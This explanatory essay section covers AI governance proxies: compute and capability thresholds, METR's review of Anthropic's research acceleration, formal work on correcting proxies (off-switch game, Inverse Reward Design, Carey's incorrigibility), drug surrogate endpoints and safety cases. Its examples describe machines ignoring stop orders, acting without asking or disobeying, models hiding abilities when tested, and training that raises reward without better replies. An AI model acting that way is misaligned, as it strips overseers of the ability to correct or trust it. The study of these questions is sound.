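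The result of a laboratory exercise is still only indirect evidence of the danger. Whether an attack happens depends on how many people want to carry one out, what materials they can get and who might stop them, and the exercise includes little of this. It must also leave out the most dangerous steps. Cheaper tests, such as multiple-choice questions about virology, are even less direct.

Such tests are better at ruling danger out than at proving it. A model that can't answer basic questions about a pathogen probably can't guide a novice through growing one, but even if it answers them all, the novice may still fail in the laboratory. As models improve, they pass the easy tests, and the developer has to rely on harder, slower ones whose results can still be unclear. Open Philanthropy, which funds research on AI risks, argues that capability evaluations are not on track to fill their role in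 these commitments.

Anthropic faced this problem in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4. Its framework required stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but the model had more knowledge of the subject than its predecessors. The company had clearly ruled out this capability in every earlier model and could not do so for Opus 4. It therefore applied the safeguards as a precaution, tightening protection against theft of the model and adding filters for a narrow set of weapons-related requests.

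Using a threshold this way risks unnecessary restrictions to avoid missing a danger. If Opus 4 was harmless, its filters blocked some legitimate biology questions for no benefit. This was tolerable because the safeguards were narrow and the model still went on sale. A company would find it much harder to take the same precaution if the framework required it to stop development.

### Has AI doubled the pace of AI research?

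Anthropic has also set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes it as the point where the company's AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

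This is hard to measure. Anthropic's case in February 2026 relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. In a May review, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report had not adequately supported its conclusion. The survey was small and its questions were too coarse, and METR had previously shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic also neglected the possibility that research would speed up a great deal before AI had fully automated it.

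In August Anthropic reported that it had still not crossed the threshold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public report that AI was making research significantly faster but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

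METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Its main findings, published in November 2026, are quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's capabilities index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, so no compute threshold would have detected the change.

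A separate METR document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that the models it had by 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that they appeared to have crossed it.

Some of the disagreement may be about what counts towards the threshold. According to 80,000 Hours, METR's best guess is that about 80 per cent of the acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI. If total progress is 1.9 times the old rate, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so its contribution alone gives a factor of 1.72. Applying the same share to the ends of the confidence interval gives a range from 1.4 to 2.4. A reader who counts all the acceleration would put Anthropic almost exactly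 at the threshold, and one who counts only AI's contribution would put it somewhat below, but the ranges are too wide for either reader to be sure which side of it Anthropic is on.

Staff opinion doesn't settle the matter. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees with access to the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but benchmark progress had only doubled. The employees may be overestimating the help they get, as programmers did in METR's trials, or doing many more tasks that matter less.

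Outsiders can't easily check METR's judgement either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to verify but argues that the details could help other companies go faster. He promises a further report on where Anthropic stands against its own policy.

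This threshold is much closer than a count of operations to what people worry about, but it takes longer to assess and is easier to dispute. METR's verdict on the July models came almost four months after the date it covered, and by then Anthropic had trained more capable ones.

### Missed dangers and needless burdens

The more it costs to act on a proxy, the better the proxy has to be. Suppose a dangerous model would do $10 billion of damage. An evaluation that costs $1 million and has an even chance of preventing the damage would save $5 billion on average if the model is dangerous, so it is worth requiring when the chance of danger is above one in 5,000. A delay that costs $500 million and is certain to prevent the damage is worth requiring only when the chance is above one in 20. The amount of computation used to train a model may be enough to identify models with a one in 5,000 chance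 of being dangerous. It gives little reason to put any particular model's chance at one in 20, so a regulator needs evidence about what the model can do before requiring the delay.

These figures support a fairly low compute threshold for registration and basic tests, with any stricter requirements depending on the test results. The main drawback of a low threshold is that it covers many harmless models. Text, image and video models also use very different amounts of compute, so a large video generator might have to go through tests designed for a chat model. A right of rebuttal like the EU's helps here, if the Commission can assess the arguments quickly.

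No compute threshold will catch every small model that matters, so a law also needs another criterion. The EU can designate models on other grounds, and Transformer suggests that a rule should also cover any model whose abilities match those of models above the threshold. Transformer's approach partly gives up the advantage of a clear number, because someone has to measure the abilities first, but a regulator could limit the measurement to models that already do well on ordinary public benchmarks.

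Capability thresholds have different weaknesses. They cover only the dangers a company thought to name, and a model that recognises a test may hide what it can do. The company usually judges its own results while it has a product waiting for release. An outside reviewer reduces that conflict of interest, as METR did, if the company gives it access and lets it publish enough for others to follow the reasoning.

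Both kinds of threshold are harder to apply to models that a company never releases. The models behind Anthropic's acceleration were internal, so the public could not test them, and a duty that begins at release would not have covered them. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. According to an analysis Ansari cites, the EU Act applies to internally deployed systems with only narrow exceptions, though nobody has worked out in detail what that requires. IT之家 reports that Kaplan's proposals include resident outside auditors and a waiting period before a company uses a new frontier model internally to develop the next one.

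## Correcting a proxy that has failed

Once a proxy is in use, people build products, budgets and routines around it, which gives them reasons to defend it when it fails. It is easier to decide beforehand what evidence would count as failure, who will look for it and what will happen if they find it. AI researchers have proposed formal rules for doing this, and ways to design machines that accept correction. Drug regulators have dealt with the same problem for decades.

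### Updating the proxy, or just stopping

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that a fixed proxy drives the features it omits to their minimum. They also studied a designer who checks the state of the world at regular intervals and either gives the machine a new proxy or switches it off. The ability to intervene guarantees nothing alone, because in the worst case the machine destroys a great deal of something the proxy omits for a tiny gain in the proxy. The only safe choice is then to switch the machine off immediately.

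They therefore assume that the machine is efficient, meaning that it reduces an omitted feature only as far as it must to raise the proxy. The designer builds each new proxy from the features with the highest *sensitivity*, which is the utility gained from a little more of a feature divided by the resources needed to produce it. Close to the current state, any increase in such a proxy also increases true utility, because resources move from less valuable uses to more valuable ones.

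In Neth's example, true utility is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty, and the limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Suppose a machine that maximises happiness has reached (4, 2), for a total of 6. A little more happiness now uses four times as much of the limit as the same amount of beauty, so the designer makes beauty the proxy. As the machine trades happiness for beauty, the total rises to about 6.64, when both features are at about 3.32. The designer then has to intervene again, because if the machine carries on, the total falls back to 6 at (2, 4) and ends at about 4.25. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore require the machine to change the world slowly relative to how often the designer updates the proxy.

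Their strongest result uses a proxy made of the most sensitive and least sensitive features, while the machine holds everything else constant. Repeated updates then lead to the best feasible state. Neth objects that the designer would need to be able to measure every feature, since any of them might enter the proxy, and that measuring sensitivity means measuring true utility. A designer who could measure true utility would hardly need a proxy. The two-feature example is less demanding, because the designer only has to know which feature is more sensitive, but this doesn't help with a feature nobody has thought of.

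Neth suggests a weaker rule, which he calls "chill optimization". The designer builds the best proxy available, optimises it until things start getting worse, then stops and tries to build a better one. The designer needs to know only whether true utility is rising or falling. The rule may never lead to the best state, and true utility could fall from the first step, but the designer at least doesn't keep optimising a proxy that has failed.

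Neth doubts that people can usually tell even this much. The harm may be noticed late. Suppose a machine at (4, 2) keeps maximising happiness, beauty falls by half a unit a month, and the designer's information is two months old. The designer sees the first fall in month three, when the total has already dropped from 6 to about 4.7. True utility may also fall for reasons unrelated to the proxy, such as a natural disaster, or appear stable because something else is improving. A comparison group that the machine does not affect would help to separate these causes. Institutions may also have legal or other reasons to keep using a proxy they know is failing.

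### Treating a stated objective as evidence

A machine could allow for mistakes in its instructions before a designer notices them. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the machine treat the reward function it receives as evidence of what the designer wanted. Designers choose a reward by imagining certain situations and checking that it leads to good behaviour there, so the reward is good evidence of what they want only in those situations.

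They express this as a probability. If w* is the true reward and w̃ the one the designer wrote, then

P(w̃ given w*) ∝ e^(β × true reward earned by following w̃ in the training environment).

A higher β means a more competent designer. The machine uses Bayes' rule to infer the likely values of w* from w̃. If two candidates for the true reward start out equally likely and would favour the same behaviour in the training environment, they remain equally likely, even if the designer wrote down only one of them.

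In the main example in "Inverse Reward Design", a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass, but she forgets that the robot might meet lava. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reaching the target earns 20 points and each step loses 1. A path around the lava takes ten steps and a path across it takes six. If the robot takes the stated reward literally, it gives lava a value of 0, so it crosses the lava for 14 points instead of going around it for 10. But the training environment had no lava, so the designer's choice of reward is equally consistent with lava being worth −10, 0 or +10.

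| True value of crossing the lava | Path around | Path across |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 10 | 4 |
| 0 | 10 | 14 |
| +10 | 10 | 24 |
| Average | 10 | 14 |

A robot that maximised the average would still cross. Uncertainty changes the robot's behaviour only if it also avoids risk, for instance by choosing the path with the better worst case, which here is the path around. The table also shows the disadvantage of this caution, which is that the robot would have avoided the unfamiliar ground even if it had been full of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot use its uncertainty to decide when to ask the designer a question.

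They tested the method in small simulated grids where lava covered 5 per cent of the test maps and none of the training maps. Robots that used it entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when no sensor reading identified lava. Both kinds of robot did worse when a program first classified each square as dirt, grass or target. The program sometimes classified lava as target, which misled the literal robots. The others had to infer the true reward from the program's classifications, which made the inference harder.

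The method needs a list of candidate rewards that includes something close to the true one. It also assumes that designers make random errors, whereas raters who like confident answers make the same error repeatedly. Nobody can yet do this calculation for everything a chat model might encounter. But developers can apply the idea without the mathematics by recording the conditions in which they checked a reward and distrusting it in others.

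### Giving a machine a reason to accept correction

Stopping rules work only if someone can stop the machine. A machine that maximises a fixed objective usually has a reason to prevent this, since it can't achieve the objective once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how uncertainty about the objective can remove that reason. In its model, a robot aims to do whatever is best for a person but does not know exactly what that is. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

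Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, works through an example from Stuart Russell. A robot called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice will approve the booking if its value to her is positive. This has a 60 per cent chance of happening, and the booking will then be worth 30 on average. Otherwise she will refuse, and the value will be zero. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average.

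The general theorem is that if the person always chooses correctly, the robot never does worse by asking than by acting or switching itself off, and it does strictly better by asking if the action might be either good or bad. The robot has to treat the person's choice as information. If it treated the off switch as a random event like a lightning strike, it would learn nothing from being switched off and would have no reason to allow it.

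But people make mistakes, and whether the robot should still ask them depends on how sure it is already. Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε. In the example, asking is worth 18 − 26ε, so Rob should ask unless she is wrong more than 31 per cent of the time. Neth then considers a more confident Rob, who thinks the value lies between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is now worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob should stop asking if Alice is wrong more than about 1.2 per cent of the time.

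*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a different model, where a robot dealing with an imperfectly rational person leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot that is too uncertain is of little use, because it can't tell which actions are worth proposing.

Neth argues that this moves the original difficulty instead of solving it. The off-switch game was meant to spare designers from writing the correct reward function. But if people sometimes give misleading answers, whether the robot asks depends on its starting beliefs about what they want, and those may be as hard to specify as the reward function. Deferring can also lose value when the robot isn't overconfident. *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts earlier work which found that a robot with a good model of an imperfectly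 rational person can serve that person better by sometimes disobeying.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that when a machine knows something a person doesn't, the person is not always worth asking, even if perfectly rational. In the paper's example, an assistant has code that would delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is the old or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely.

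| Computer | Running old code | Running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. An assistant that can explain everything it knows has no such reason to act without asking. Partial fixes are less reliable. Garber and colleagues find cases in which the machine's optimal policy is to ask less often when the person has more information.

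*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) raises the most serious objection to correcting a proxy. An off switch is most needed when the designers have made a mistake, but that mistake may be in the part of the program meant to make the machine defer. In Carey's example, a programming error reverses a sign in the machine's reward function 10 per cent of the time. In half of those cases, the machine is certain that it should continue, so it ignores the order to stop and causes a loss of 50. Every other case yields at most 2, so the average is at most 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6, whatever the human does.

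If the designers instead build in a stop command that the machine must obey, the human can get an average of 0.9. This works only if the machine can't avoid the situations in which the command applies. Carey concludes that safety should depend on one small component that people can verify, rather than on a complete and correct model of human values. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that no single reward function can satisfy all the usual conditions for accepting correction. It proposes separate objectives ranked in a strict order, with shutdown above the task.

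Neth points out that nothing in today's language models obviously corresponds to the decision rules in these theorems, so developers can't rely on the theorems for a chat model. Carey's advice still applies. The means of stopping a model should be outside the model and simple enough to test, and the decision to stop it should not depend on the measure that may have failed.

### A surrogate that improved while patients died

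Medicine has the most developed system for acting on a proxy and checking it later. A *surrogate endpoint* is a measurement researchers use in place of the outcome patients care about, such as blood pressure instead of strokes. Using one makes trials shorter and smaller, because blood pressure changes within weeks, while strokes may take years to occur.

The best-known failure involved irregular heartbeats. The *Preliminary report* (1989) of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) explains that people who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, but that nobody knew whether treating the extra beats reduced the risk. Doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats anyway, according to the Japanese *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*.

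CAST tested this practice on people who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra beats an hour. The researchers first confirmed that one of the drugs suppressed a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo. Everyone in the comparison had therefore already improved on the surrogate. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months.

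| | Patients | Deaths | Share who died |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 755 | 63 | 8.3% |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% |

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients. Most of the extra deaths were from irregular heartbeats, the danger the drugs were supposed to reduce. Irregular heartbeats killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Doctors watching individual patients could easily have missed this, since heart attack survivors were known to be at risk and each patient's heart trace looked better. Only a randomised comparison of the true outcome, death, revealed the harm.

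The review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors then applied the warning from CAST too broadly, extending it to many kinds of heart disease that the trial did not study. Evidence that a proxy has failed, like evidence that it works, may not apply outside the conditions that were tested.

### Prentice's criterion

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test for surrogates. *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989) requires that a test for whether a treatment affects the surrogate also be a valid test for whether it affects the true outcome. The main condition is that, once we know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment the patient received tells us nothing more about the outcome:

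P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate).

The *Encyclopedia of Cancer* entry *Prentice Criteria* explains this condition as a single path from the treatment to the outcome, through the surrogate. The heart drugs suppressed extra beats, but they failed the condition because they had a second path to the outcome, which was that they also caused fatal irregular rhythms. A patient on a drug could therefore have fewer extra beats than one on placebo and still be more likely to die.

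The surrogate in CAST predicted death among untreated patients. This correlation is necessary but not sufficient, because it doesn't show what happens to the outcome when a treatment changes the surrogate. Molenberghs (1998) lists Prentice's other conditions: the treatment must affect both the surrogate and the outcome, and the surrogate must be related to the outcome. Later statisticians relaxed the main condition by estimating how much of the treatment's effect goes through the surrogate. Molenberghs (2002) cautions that Prentice's conditions are hard to verify and match his definition exactly only when the surrogate and the outcome are both yes-or-no measures.

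The criterion applies well to AI training, where the treatment is a training run, the surrogate is the reward score and the outcome is how good a reply really is. Two replies with the same score should then be equally good on average, whether the model wrote them before or after training. A developer can test this by having experts judge replies from both versions of the model that have about the same reward score. Suppose they judge 400 from each version, and accept 80 per cent of the earlier replies but only 68 per cent of the later ones. The margin of error for the difference is about 6 points, so training has probably raised the score partly in a way that doesn't improve the replies. Wen and colleagues' experiments showed this pattern. Evaluators approved more answers after training, although hardly any more were correct.

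This test is more informative than checking before training whether the reward model agrees with raters. It still depends on experts who can recognise a good reply, and a developer has to repeat it after each substantial round of training.

### Approval now, proof later

Prentice's criterion would rule out nearly every surrogate if regulators insisted on it. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used a compromise called accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious conditions. A company may sell a drug that improves a surrogate "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, usually one that measures the outcome itself, and the FDA can withdraw approval if the trial fails or the company doesn't carry it out diligently.

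Companies have often been late with confirmatory trials. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department reported that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals had incomplete confirmatory trials, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date. A company with a drug already on sale has little to gain from a trial that might end its sales. Patients are also less willing to risk getting a placebo once they can get the drug from a doctor.

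Withdrawing a drug's approval can be slow even when the trial result is clear. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. The confirmatory trial found in 2019 that it neither reduced premature births nor improved babies' health. The FDA proposed withdrawal in 2020, but the manufacturer contested this and the approval ended only in 2023, so women could still receive the drug for about four years after the trial.

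Congress changed the rules in December 2022. The FDA can now require a company to have the confirmatory trial under way before approval, when patients are easier to recruit. The agency must specify conditions for the trial, which may include a target completion date, and companies must report progress every six months. The law also makes it an offence not to pursue the trial diligently and sets out a faster procedure for withdrawing approval.

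### What carries over from drugs to AI

The most useful lesson for AI is when to start the confirmatory trial. METR had trouble recruiting programmers for its second experiment because many no longer wanted to work without AI, just as patients avoid placebos once a drug is on sale. A developer who wants to know whether a new reward makes people better off should therefore start the comparison before releasing a model trained on it to everyone. The rules for accelerated approval also specify the true outcome and make permission to sell the drug depend on checking it.

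The main difference from a drug trial is that a policy changes at every training step in whatever direction raises its score, so it will tend to find ways to raise the score without improving the true outcome, if any exist. Drug companies also select molecules partly for their effect on a surrogate, but the chosen molecule stays the same throughout the trial and afterwards. Another difference is that a model may recognise that it is being tested.

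A successful confirmatory trial remains informative about a drug for a long time, but a similar study of one AI model may reveal little about the next. AI companies replace models within months, so a four-year trial would produce results about a model no longer in use. Developers need faster checks, or checks on a whole training method, repeated for each new model. These are less convincing than a large trial that measures the final outcome, so permission based on them should expire sooner.

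An AI model can be withdrawn faster than a drug. OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day, while removing the drug Makena took years. A developer can also keep the old version ready and randomly assign some users to it, which provides a comparison group. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that define it, the company can no longer withdraw the model because anyone may have a copy.

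### Safety cases and what would defeat them

Faster correction is useful only if people know when to order it. A *safety case* is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Companies in industries such as nuclear power and railways have long written them. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reports that it has introduced safety cases for its models. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

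A safety case helps with correction if the developer states in advance what evidence would defeat it. Suppose a developer argues that a new reward has not made its model more sycophantic, and cites experts who judged 400 replies. The argument would fail if experts rated new replies lower than old ones with the same reward score, if the model could tell the test conversations from real ones, or if a group of users without the update made better decisions than those with it. Writing down these conditions before release makes it harder to explain away such evidence afterwards. When OpenAI's testers felt that the updated GPT-4o was slightly off, nobody had agreed beforehand how much weight to give their impressions.

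Each defeating condition also needs a measurement, a person who checks it and an action to take when the condition is met. Otherwise the system that can halt a model in 35 seconds may go unused for months.

The weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people who prepared it assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway. A safety case for an AI model can fail in the same way, particularly if all of its evidence comes from measures that the developer also used in training. An outside reviewer whose job is to find a condition that would defeat the case would reduce this risk, and should be able to add conditions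 that the developer left out.

### A worked specification for a compute threshold

A compute threshold is well suited to this treatment because better algorithms will make it outdated in a fairly predictable way. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an expert panel regularly revise the threshold, using tests of broad ability to decide how far to move it. The paper's threshold would trigger a halt to training, but the same method suits a less strict rule. The specification below uses invented figures for a rule that requires developers to register large models and test them for dangerous abilities.

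| Part of the rule | Specification |
|---|---|
| Proxy | 10^25 training operations, including reinforcement learning |
| Target | Models that could substantially help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack |
| Independent check | The regulator tests 60 randomly chosen models below the threshold, plus the 20 that score highest on public benchmarks, using tests it keeps secret |
| Review dates | 1 March and 1 September, or within 30 days of a serious incident |
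| Who decides | The head of the regulator, after outside experts confirm the test results |
| If the check finds a dangerous model | Within 30 days, the threshold falls to that model's training operations divided by 2.5 |
| If the check is late or inconclusive | The threshold is divided by 2.5 automatically |

The regulator uses the random sample to estimate how common dangerous models are below the threshold. If 5 per cent of these models were dangerous, a sample of 60 would have a less than 5 per cent chance of including none of them. If only one in 1,000 were dangerous, that chance would be 94 per cent. The regulator therefore also tests the models with the highest benchmark scores, where a dangerous ability is more likely. These scores can mislead too, but the regulator uses them only to choose which models to test.

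The figure of 2.5 comes from the estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year. Over six months it would fall by a factor of about 2.45, the square root of six. If the September check found a dangerous model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations, the threshold would drop to 1.6 × 10^24, because a developer could probably reach the same ability with about that much by the next review. If progress is faster than the estimate, the margin will be too small, so the regulator should recalculate the margin at each review.

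The last row of the table matters most because checks often arrive late, as accelerated approval has shown. If a missed review left the threshold unchanged, developers just below it would benefit from delay. Under this rule, two missed reviews would reduce the threshold to 1.6 × 10^24, which roughly keeps pace with better algorithms. Developers would then have a reason to cooperate with the check, and the regulator would have a reason to finish it, since a lower threshold means more registrations to process. Some harmless models would need tests as a result, which is acceptable when the duty is light but would make this rule a poor default for a ban.

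The legislature would have to approve the formula in advance, so that the head of the regulator could apply it without a new law. A company could challenge the result in court, but the new threshold would apply in the meantime, which avoids the delay that kept Makena on sale. The regulator also needs a way to relax the rule. If 60 models just above the threshold all passed their tests, it could exempt that range until the next review.

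Lowering the threshold would cover models that are already on the market. Their developers would have 60 days to register and test them, and would have to add safeguards to any model that failed, or withdraw it. Neither remedy would work for a model whose weights are already public, so the rule should require developers to test any model within a factor of ten of the threshold before publishing its weights.
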